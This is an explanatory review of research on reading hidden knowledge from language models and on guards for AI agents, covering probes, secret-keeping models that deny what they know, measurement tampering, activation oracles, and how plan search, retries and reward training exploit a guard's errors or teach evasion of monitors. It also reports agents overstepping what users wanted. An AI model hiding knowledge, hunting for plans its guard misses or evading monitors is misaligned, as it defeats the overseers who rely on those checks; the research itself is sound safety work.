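Researchers can already search a trained network for particular facts, though nobody can yet explain one in the way the Alignment Research Center hopes to. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement in it is true. If a predictor has computed that a plan will lose the diamond, a probe might detect this in the activations even if the predictor's answer leaves it out.

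Training a probe usually requires correctly labeled examples, which people can provide only when they already know the answer. The best-known early attempt to read a model's knowledge therefore used no labels.

### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and records the language model's activations as it processes each. The method then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe trained on the results can't simply detect which word came last.

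The probe turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average, over all the questions, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero without learning anything, so the second term penalises that. Two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. The formula doesn't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false", so the researchers used whichever interpretation scored better on the test questions.

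The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models, on ten sets of questions about subjects ranging from film reviews to common sense. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one of the answers. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the method missed.

Burns and colleagues also began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the models to give wrong answers. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would hope for this result from a method that detects a model's latent knowledge rather than its answers. However, these prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes from a single model.

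A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the formula is not specific to truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter z, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, so a probe that detects the letter z gets a perfect score.

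The proof shows that such probes can exist but doesn't show that training finds them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of the human simulator. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everybody copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, an opinion chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a further test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and for one category of text almost half the probes still learned to predict her opinion. If Alice owned the vault, such a probe would report that the diamond was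 safe whenever she would think so.

According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method fails because, once the subtraction has removed the most prominent difference between the two texts, it picks up the next most prominent one, which may not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect other consistency-based methods to have similar trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a person it is simulating. The same concern applies to training a model to give answers that support each other.

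### Alice, Bob and the harder questions

Labels may still help if a probe trained on easy questions continues to track the truth on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt, but makes a systematic error if the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, it accepts a sum for Bob only if the first digit is one too high.

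The researchers trained their probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same on these questions, so a probe could learn to detect either. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the two differ.

They measured how often a probe ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

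This is useful evidence about the impossibility theorem's premise of indifference, which allows training to return either an honest reporter or one that only seems honest. Two explanations fitted the training data, and the probes mostly learned the true one. Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to answer.

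There are also reasons to expect that the truth will be harder to extract from a real predictor. The quirky models had learned to give Alice correct answers to the same kinds of question, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find. The false alternative that a probe might have found instead was the model's own output. For a guard, the greater concern is a probe that learns what a person would believe, as in the experiment with Alice's film reviews.

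Contrast-consistent search covered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Its supposed advantage is that it can also learn from questions nobody can label, but it covered only 15% when trained on all the questions. It was also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues replaced their single question format with a mix of phrasings on one model, its score fell from 67% of the gap to about zero, while the best method trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

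Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple anomaly detector, which distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. But Johnston and colleagues later had mixed results with such detectors.

### The vault as a computer program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the diamond-in-the-vault scenario as short programs. The vault is a list that starts with one item, a diamond. Lines of code written for a protector and a robber then add, remove or replace items. At the end, three measurements check the shine of the shiniest item, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

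A program can make all three measurements normal even though the diamond is gone. In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains in the vault, and other lines rewrite the functions that report the shine and the description.

A language model first learned to predict the measurements from the code, as the predictor in the original story forecasts footage. The researchers also had a trusted set of simple programs without tampering. The remaining programs were more complicated, and tampering made all three measurements wrong in about one in ten of them. The researchers gave the detection methods the measurements for these programs but did not tell them whether the diamond was there. The methods had to rank the cases where the diamond was really there above those where it only seemed to be.

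One method trains a probe on the model's activations to recognise failed tampering. For example, if a robber fools two sensors but forgets the third, the readings disagree, and people can see that something is wrong without knowing what. The probe may also recognise tampering that succeeds. Another method removes from the activations the information about what the measurements will show, then trains a probe on what is left, using the trusted cases.

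Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper contradicts itself about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. The text says none came close, while the summary table lists all four as nearly matching it.

The researchers built three other datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditor instead. Among the methods without access to the true labels, the probe for inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect. A probe with access to those labels was nearly perfect, so the model had the information and the other methods failed to extract it. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance, ranking fake successes above real ones. Mallen and colleagues' finding that probes trained on trusted cases go on to track the truth therefore doesn't hold in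 general.

In another dataset, the measurements were test results for computer functions, and some incorrect functions passed every test. None of the special methods improved much on the baselines, and even a probe trained on the true labels did poorly, so the model may not have known which functions were wrong. If so, the failure was not due to the elicitation methods, but a guard would still let the faulty code through.

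### Models with a secret

None of these models had learned to deny what it knew. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of chat model to use a piece of information while refusing to admit it:

- A "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word but never says the word.
- Another gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, and denies knowing the user's sex.
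- A third follows an instruction hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, without ever revealing it.

The researchers had planted every secret themselves, so they knew what it was. They used a smaller language model as the auditor, to imitate people supervising a more capable system. The auditor was given one exchange with the model keeping the secret and the output of an extraction method, and had to guess the secret. The auditor for the encoded instructions could not decode them, but it knew what kind of secret to look for, which is more help than someone guarding against an unknown trick would have.

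The most successful methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. One was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model complete it. Another was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. Both led to success rates above 90% when the secret was the user's sex or the hidden instruction. They worked much worse on the Taboo models, because training had strongly suppressed the secret word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

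Methods that used the model's activations helped less. One works out which words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into a small number of recognisable features. Both were more useful when the model was answering an ordinary question than when somebody asked it for the secret. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct request without using the secret, so the secret may not be present in its activations.

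For a guard, this means it matters when a probe reads the model. The vault's predictor needs to know about tampering to forecast the footage, so a good time to probe it is during forecasting. If it then answers "Is the diamond safe?" by a shortcut that doesn't use this knowledge, a probe that reads only the answering stage could miss the tampering.

An earlier draft of the study also overstated how well these methods worked. The training data for two kinds of model was so narrow that traces of the secret appeared throughout their activations. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the methods that used activations then largely failed on Taboo.

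Planted secrets may still be easier to find than secrets that arise in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which have correct knowledge about politically sensitive topics but conceal it because of how their developer trained them. The three methods that recovered the most correct facts were starting the model's reply for it, putting worked examples in the prompt, and training the model to be honest. The best of these also worked on leading open-weight models.

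The same study tested ways to detect when the models were lying. Prompting a language model to classify the answers came close to the best achievable result, and probes did about as well with less compute. The researchers knew the correct facts, so they could tell which answers were lies. A lie about a new method of tampering might be much harder to detect, because a classifier that judges by the text would have no independent knowledge of the method.

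### Putting activations into words

An ordinary probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations from another model and answer any question about them in plain language. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the method adds an activation from the examined model to the oracle's own:

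h′ = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the activation being examined, and the vertical bars stand for a vector's length. The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the oracle's own, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about the examined model's instructions. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations, which requires no human labels.

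Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to the secret-keeping models, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from models with extra training. The oracles named the Taboo word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method using activations. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

Such scores depend a lot on the details of the test. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an activation oracle reading from a layer where the secret word is easy to find averaged 0.79 on secret words. A method that needed no special training and only looked up an activation's closest matches in a stored collection scored 0.73, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.51.

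An oracle may also succeed for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In the vault, such an oracle would recover the planned actions and the forecast footage, then answer as a person who had seen them would. It would be a human simulator even though it had access to everything the predictor knows.

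Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with facts that weren't in the text. They trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles can extract knowledge that the text doesn't contain, but they miss most of it.

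Activation oracles also give an answer even when they have little to go on, because nothing in their training taught them to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report that they often guess wrong. A guard that compares a risk with a limit needs a measure of how reliable each answer is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) measures this using secret-word models. Since the testers know the word, they can check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They can't do this for answers about a plan whose outcome nobody knows.

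Further training can make an oracle worse at particular subjects. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for specific concepts in oracles trained this way. An oracle with a blind spot for camera tampering might score well on a general test but still miss the tampering that the vault's owner needs it to detect.

Training an activation oracle still relies partly on questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need them. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. By the researchers' own measurements, the descriptions become more informative during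 training. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes the method as part of the company's pre-release safety testing of Claude models.

As with the ELK prize entries that rewarded useful answers, the two models could develop a private code. The reward depends on whether the second model can rebuild the activation, not on whether a human reader would understand the words the same way that model does. So far the descriptions read as plausible accounts of what a model is processing, which is some evidence against an elaborate code. But a few words with unexpected meanings would be hard to notice in otherwise sensible descriptions.

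Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original gives a rough measure of what the description leaves out. This is relevant to Bengio and colleagues' worry that a network may hold information it can't express. But even a small difference could matter. If a description accounts for 95% of an activation, the other 5% might be noise, or it might include the fact that the camera is replaying old footage.

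### Telling the model who is judging

Another approach is to train the model so that its ordinary answers are honest. A model trained on the verdicts of a fallible judge may learn to give answers the judge will approve of, whether or not they are true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tells the model how reliable the judge is with each training example. When people later use the model, they tell it that the judge can't be misled. The method is similar to contextualisation, which attaches a source to every claim.

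In one experiment, a model saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward imitated a judge who likes agreement. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s measured how suggestible the judge was. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model saw a label giving the value of s. The researchers then tested the model with a label for a judge who was not suggestible at all.

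Models trained with labels had a false agreement rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Randomly assigned labels gave no such benefit, so the model was using the information in the labels. These averages come from nine training runs with very different results. In six runs the model learned to follow the labels, and in the other three it kept agreeing with wrong answers.

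The test was also easier than it may sound, because the correct answer earned more than agreement whenever s was below 1, which was half the range used in training. So the model had been rewarded for honesty under the stricter judges and only had to continue that pattern. Every judge in the experiment could add, whereas the owner of the vault can't tell a perfect fake from the real diamond.

The researchers' other experiment was a harder test, because the training data had no examples of the desired behaviour. A model was trained on articles with four political slants, each labelled with its slant, and then had to write without bias. Harris and colleagues report that 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, although it also refused more often. The labels therefore offset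 a little less than half of the drop caused by the slanted articles. The researchers treat the result only as an indication, because the language model that scored the responses was closely related to the one that wrote the articles.

In the vault example, the label would have to describe a judge who always knows where the diamond is. The model might interpret this as intended, or as a very careful person with good cameras, since that would also fit every example people could have checked. The better the model understands the idea of a judge who can't be fooled, the more promising the method is, but the model's answers about undetectable thefts would not show which meaning it had learned.

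### Tests with an answer key

The testers knew the truth in every experiment here and never depended on the model knowing more than they did. They simulated that gap in knowledge by withholding information from the method or from an auditor.

| Experiment | What the testers withheld | How they knew the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search (Burns and colleagues) | All labels during training | The datasets came with answers |
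| Quirky models (Mallen and colleagues) | Labels for Bob's prompts and hard questions | The datasets came with answers |
| Diamond programs (Roger and colleagues) | Whether the diamond was there in the complicated programs | They could run the code |
| Secret-keeping models (Cywiński and colleagues) | The secret, from a smaller auditor | They had chosen the secret |
| Addition problems (Harris and colleagues) | Rewards from the strictest judges | The sums were trivial |

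There is no obvious way around this because, as Mallen and colleagues note, a method can't be tested against answers that even experts don't know. The tests can show that a method overcomes the limits of a deliberately weakened overseer. To trust it in the vault, one has to assume that going from a weak overseer to an ordinary person is similar to going from an ordinary person to a predictor that knows more than anyone. That assumption is more believable for a theft that involves familiar things in an unfamiliar order than for one that relies on undiscovered physics.

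The failures are easier to interpret. If a method learns Alice's opinion when the testers know the right answer, they have no reason to trust it when they don't. These tests can therefore rule out methods, and they have largely ruled out contrast-consistent search in its original form.

A probe that scores well is still hard to use as a guard if harmful plans are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in a thousand would lose the diamond, and that a probe flags 90% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones. Out of a million plans, the guard would let through 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones and block 99,900 harmless ones. A stricter probe would catch more thefts but also block more harmless plans, and the owner can't work out the right cut-off without examples of thefts that he is unable to recognise. The scores for the quirky models and the diamond programs don't depend on a cut-off,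 because they measure only how well a probe ranks cases.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the predictor's own answers, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose the predictor's answers miss 10% of harmful plans and a probe misses 20%. If the mistakes are independent and the guard blocks a plan when either flags it, 2% of harmful plans get through. If both follow what a person would believe, they miss the same plans, and 10% get through. The guard's owner could estimate how much the mistakes overlap for thefts he knows how to stage, but not for thefts that would deceive him too.

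## What happens when the agent searches for plans the guardrail misses

A guard that misses one dangerous plan in a thousand may be good enough if dangerous plans are rare and reach it by chance. It offers much less protection against an agent that keeps looking for a plan that will pass. If the guard misses each dangerous plan independently with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one of n such plans gets through is

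1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 plans this is 63%, and for 10,000 it is over 99.99%.

In practice, a guard's misses are correlated. The guard will probably judge two nearly identical plans the same way, so the agent may gain little by resubmitting a rejected plan with small changes. But if the guard misjudges a whole class of plans, most of them will pass, and the agent has to find the class only once. For a human simulator, that class includes every theft that would fool a person.

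An agent can get a harmful plan past the guard without intending to deceive it. Suppose the vault's owner asks for cheaper security. The agent's ten cheapest plans would all leave the diamond exposed, and the guard recognises the danger in nine of them. If the agent takes the cheapest plan the guard allows, it will carry out the one the guard missed. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, known as Goodhart's law, in which the gap between a score and the quality it stands for widens as optimisation gets stronger, whatever the optimiser intends.

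This limits what the accuracy of a Scientist AI can guarantee. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident errors become very rare among the questions that come up in use, but an agent's search changes which questions come up. Their safety theorem excludes adversarial queries, and a plan that an agent selected because the guard would approve it is in effect one.

### Trying again after a refusal

An agent that responds to each refusal by proposing another plan leaves a record of refusals. If the guardrail's miss rate is 0.001, an agent that keeps submitting dangerous plans will be refused 999 times on average before one gets through. If people suspend the agent at the first refusal while they investigate, they will nearly always stop it before a dangerous plan gets through. The 63% figure applies only if nobody responds to the refusals.

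Anthropic already runs a broadly similar guard in Claude Code, its programming agent. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews the riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person.

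The benefit of a limit of three depends on the guard's miss rate. If misses were independent, a guard that misses 0.1% of dangerous actions would let at least one through in three attempts 0.3% of the time. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At that rate, the chance would be 43%.

The limit also has to cover all copies of an agent together. Roughly 1,200 agents shared a message board during the attack on Hugging Face. If each made three attempts, the total would be 3,600. With a guardrail that misses one plan in a thousand, that many attempts would have a 97% chance of finding at least one miss.

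### Training on the verdict

An agent may get few refusals in use because it already learned during training which plans the guard approves. If developers reward an agent whenever the guard approves its plans, training reinforces both safer plans and plans that the guard wrongly approves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a small example of the second effect, in which an agent raised its score from an AI judge while its precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

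Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't remove the problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that weak penalties failed to suppress unwanted behaviour, while strong ones risked teaching models to evade the monitor. Low monitor readings also don't show that training worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found equally low readings in training runs with little cheating and in runs where the model cheated almost all the time.

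The obvious remedy is to avoid using the guard's verdicts to train the agent or to choose between finished agents, so that the guard remains an independent check. The Scientist AI proposal does not clearly follow this rule. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the predictor could evaluate an agent's policy during training and propose safer modifications, then filter the agent's actions once it is deployed. Consequence-invariance doesn't forbid this, because it restricts only how developers train the predictor. Developers could use one predictor to train the agent and another as the guard, but this would help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

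### Ranking plans by predicted approval

A planner can also search before proposing a plan, by generating many candidates, predicting how the guard would rate each one, and submitting the best. The guard evaluates only that plan, so there may be no refusals to count. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in asking the Scientist AI itself for plans, because picking highly probable plans might mimic reward maximisation, and a goal that is hard to reach safely might lead the search to loopholes.

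Developers use the same procedure, called best-of-N sampling, to choose among a language model's answers. A scoring model rates N answers and the system returns the highest-rated one. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N can make it easier to find answers that exploit the scorer's errors.

Suppose every candidate plan has a true 5% risk of losing the diamond, and the guard's estimates differ from this by random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. The lowest estimate is then typically about 1.1% among ten candidates and about 0.2% among 1,000, even though the true risk is still 5%. To allow for a search of 1,000 plans, the limit would have to be about 25 times stricter. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, N, because the largest of N such errors is on average at most √(2 ln N),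 a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-N sampling.

If the candidate plans differ in real risk, ranking them also finds safer ones, so a wider search may help at first but can still go wrong later. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. It shows that more samples can make the result worse if the wrong answers' scores vary widely enough.

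The same can happen with plans. In this invented example, one candidate plan in 100 is harmful. The guard typically estimates a 0.7% risk for a harmless plan and a 12% risk for a harmful one, but its estimates vary three times as much for harmful plans (a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.5 for harmless plans).

| Candidates | Typical lowest estimate, harmless plans | Typical lowest estimate, harmful plans |
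|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.04% |

With the same guard, the top-ranked plan is harmful about 5% of the time when the agent searches 10,000 candidates and about 75% of the time when it searches a million.

Even a light search can do damage if the guard's worst errors are on common plans. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of optimising a flawed score in a toy problem with five possible outputs. When the score overrated rare outputs, optimisation first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. When the score's largest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start.

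A planner is less dangerous if it has no access to the guard's estimates, though it may learn to predict them. Designers can also limit how many candidates it considers or how far ahead it plans. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that a shorter planning horizon can limit how much an agent exploits a reward over several steps. The guard can use a wider safety margin where its estimates are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also propose that it reject plans that rest on extremely improbable premises, where its estimates may be unreliable.

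Such caution depends on the guard having some sign that it may be wrong. *Tail Competition* also offers a rule, based only on the scores, for when to stop sampling, but says that cases where wrong answers score higher on average than right ones need further study. A human simulator could produce such cases, because it may rate a flawless deception as safer than an honest plan with visible risks.

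### Small risks that add up

An agent can also cause harm through many steps that each look safe, and checking each step does not rule this out. The safety argument for the Scientist AI therefore needs a separate assumption, called guardrail adequacy, that the total rise in the log-odds of harm stays within A_safe when the guard uses the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues add that, for a real deployment, developers must also establish how the rises at single steps combine.

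If they can do so, Bengio and colleagues suggest treating A_safe as a risk budget. The simplest version gives every step an equal share. With a budget of 1 and 1,000 steps whose rises add up, each step may add 0.001. If the risk without the agent is 0.1%, a single step may raise it only to 0.1001%, so the guard would have to detect a change in probability of one in a million.

An online budget instead subtracts each step's rise as it occurs. The agent could use 0.6 on one necessary but risky step and have 0.4 left for the rest. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, including whether the budget should reset between episodes. If it reset to 1 every day, the agent could raise the log-odds of harm by 7 in a week, which would multiply the odds by about 1,100.

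The paper's rule compares releasing one prediction with withholding it, leaving the treatment of all other questions unchanged, so the separate rises need not add up to the combined rise. Suppose the vault's agent asks to switch off an alarm for maintenance, and later to unlock a door for a delivery. Each step may be nearly harmless alone, but together they leave the diamond unprotected.

The rises do add up if the guard compares "take this step, then stop" with "stop now", given everything that has already happened. Write L₀ for the log-odds of harm if the agent does nothing, and Lₖ for the log-odds if it stops after k steps. Then

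(L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (Lₙ − Lₙ₋₁) = Lₙ − L₀

provided that no new evidence arrives along the way. If switching off the alarm adds 0.1 and unlocking the door then adds 2.9, the guard allows the first step and stops the second. The drawback is that some good plans have a dangerous middle. Moving the diamond across town may be safe overall, but stopping halfway would not be, so this guard would refuse to let the move begin.

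Any such budget needs a record of past steps. The predictor has no memory between questions, so the code around it has to keep the record and include it in each question.

### How capable must the guard be?

When Bengio launched LawZero, TRT World quoted him as saying that the guard must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. He hoped that a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used to guard other AI systems. Those systems will have improved by then, so the guard would have to improve too.

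A weaker guard might be enough if judging a plan is easier than making one, just as multiplying two large primes takes a computer an instant while recovering them from their product can take too long to be practical. The guard receives a finished plan, can spend extra time on it, and has only one question to answer. But multiplying two proposed factors is a complete check of them, whereas the effects of a plan depend on the rest of the world. The guard has to consider every way the plan could do harm, and a single oversight can let a harmful plan pass. It can easily judge a plan to lock the doors, but will have much more trouble with a plan that depends on a fact about transistors its predictor has not learned.

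Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. When the company first described the guard in Claude Code, it ran on Sonnet 4.6, which is less capable than the Opus models whose actions it might review. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had recognised that an action, such as a deletion, was dangerous, but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. So the weaker model usually understood what the stronger one was about to do. However, these agents were trying to help their users and had no apparent reason to choose actions that the guard would misunderstand.

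A guard can also outperform the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the guard stopped 89%. However, a persistent search would soon get past a guard that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

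The miss rate also varies with the test. It was 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data. On attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of them to improve the guard. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% on a separate test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. That figure is second-hand, but such differences would be expected if the guard's errors cluster in borderline cases. An agent searching for plans that the guard approves would tend to end up among those cases, so the average miss rate over typical cases is weak evidence of how well the guard would withstand the search.

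A more capable agent may also be more persuasive. Anthropic therefore shows its guard the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, the guard performed worse when it was also given the explanations and the outputs of the agent's tools. A Scientist AI would treat an explanation as something the agent said, which may not be true. Both designs make the guard harder to persuade, but neither gives it knowledge it lacks.

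Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether a guardrail can guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. They expect stronger guarantees to require constraints on the agent as well, and suggest starting with an agent built from a Scientist AI. Such an agent would know little that the guardrail didn't. But by ranking plans, it could still select for the guardrail's errors without knowing which estimates are wrong.

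### The cost of caution

A stricter guard leaves fewer harmful plans for a search to find, but it also stops more harmless actions. Suppose 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, and the guard stops 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million actions, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 99,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 stop in 1,000 is correct. For half the stops to be correct, the guard could stop only about 1 harmless action in 100,000.

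Anthropic's guard first applies a quick filter, which in testing wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which the agent had overstepped. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Even at 0.4%, a task with 1,000 such actions would be wrongly stopped about four times. Anthropic therefore lets the agent try again, although retries also give a dangerous plan more chances to get past the guard.

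False alarms weaken human review too. If people had to investigate every stop in the example above, they would look at about 1,000 harmless actions for each harmful one. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents. A guard that asks a person to review a command it stopped may therefore do better to show the whole plan instead of the one command.

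Investigators can also concentrate on repeated refusals. If false alarms were independent, a guard that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions would stop three harmless actions in a row only one time in a million. In practice, false alarms cluster, because an honest agent whose action is wrongly stopped will often try something similar next.

Checking fewer actions also reduces false alarms. Claude Code, for example, lets its agent read files and edit the current project without a check by the classifier. If 99% of the ten million actions skipped the check and all the harmful ones were still checked, the guard would make only about 1,000 wrong stops, and 1 stop in 11 would be correct. But the exemptions have to be narrow, because the guard can't stop any harmful action they cover.
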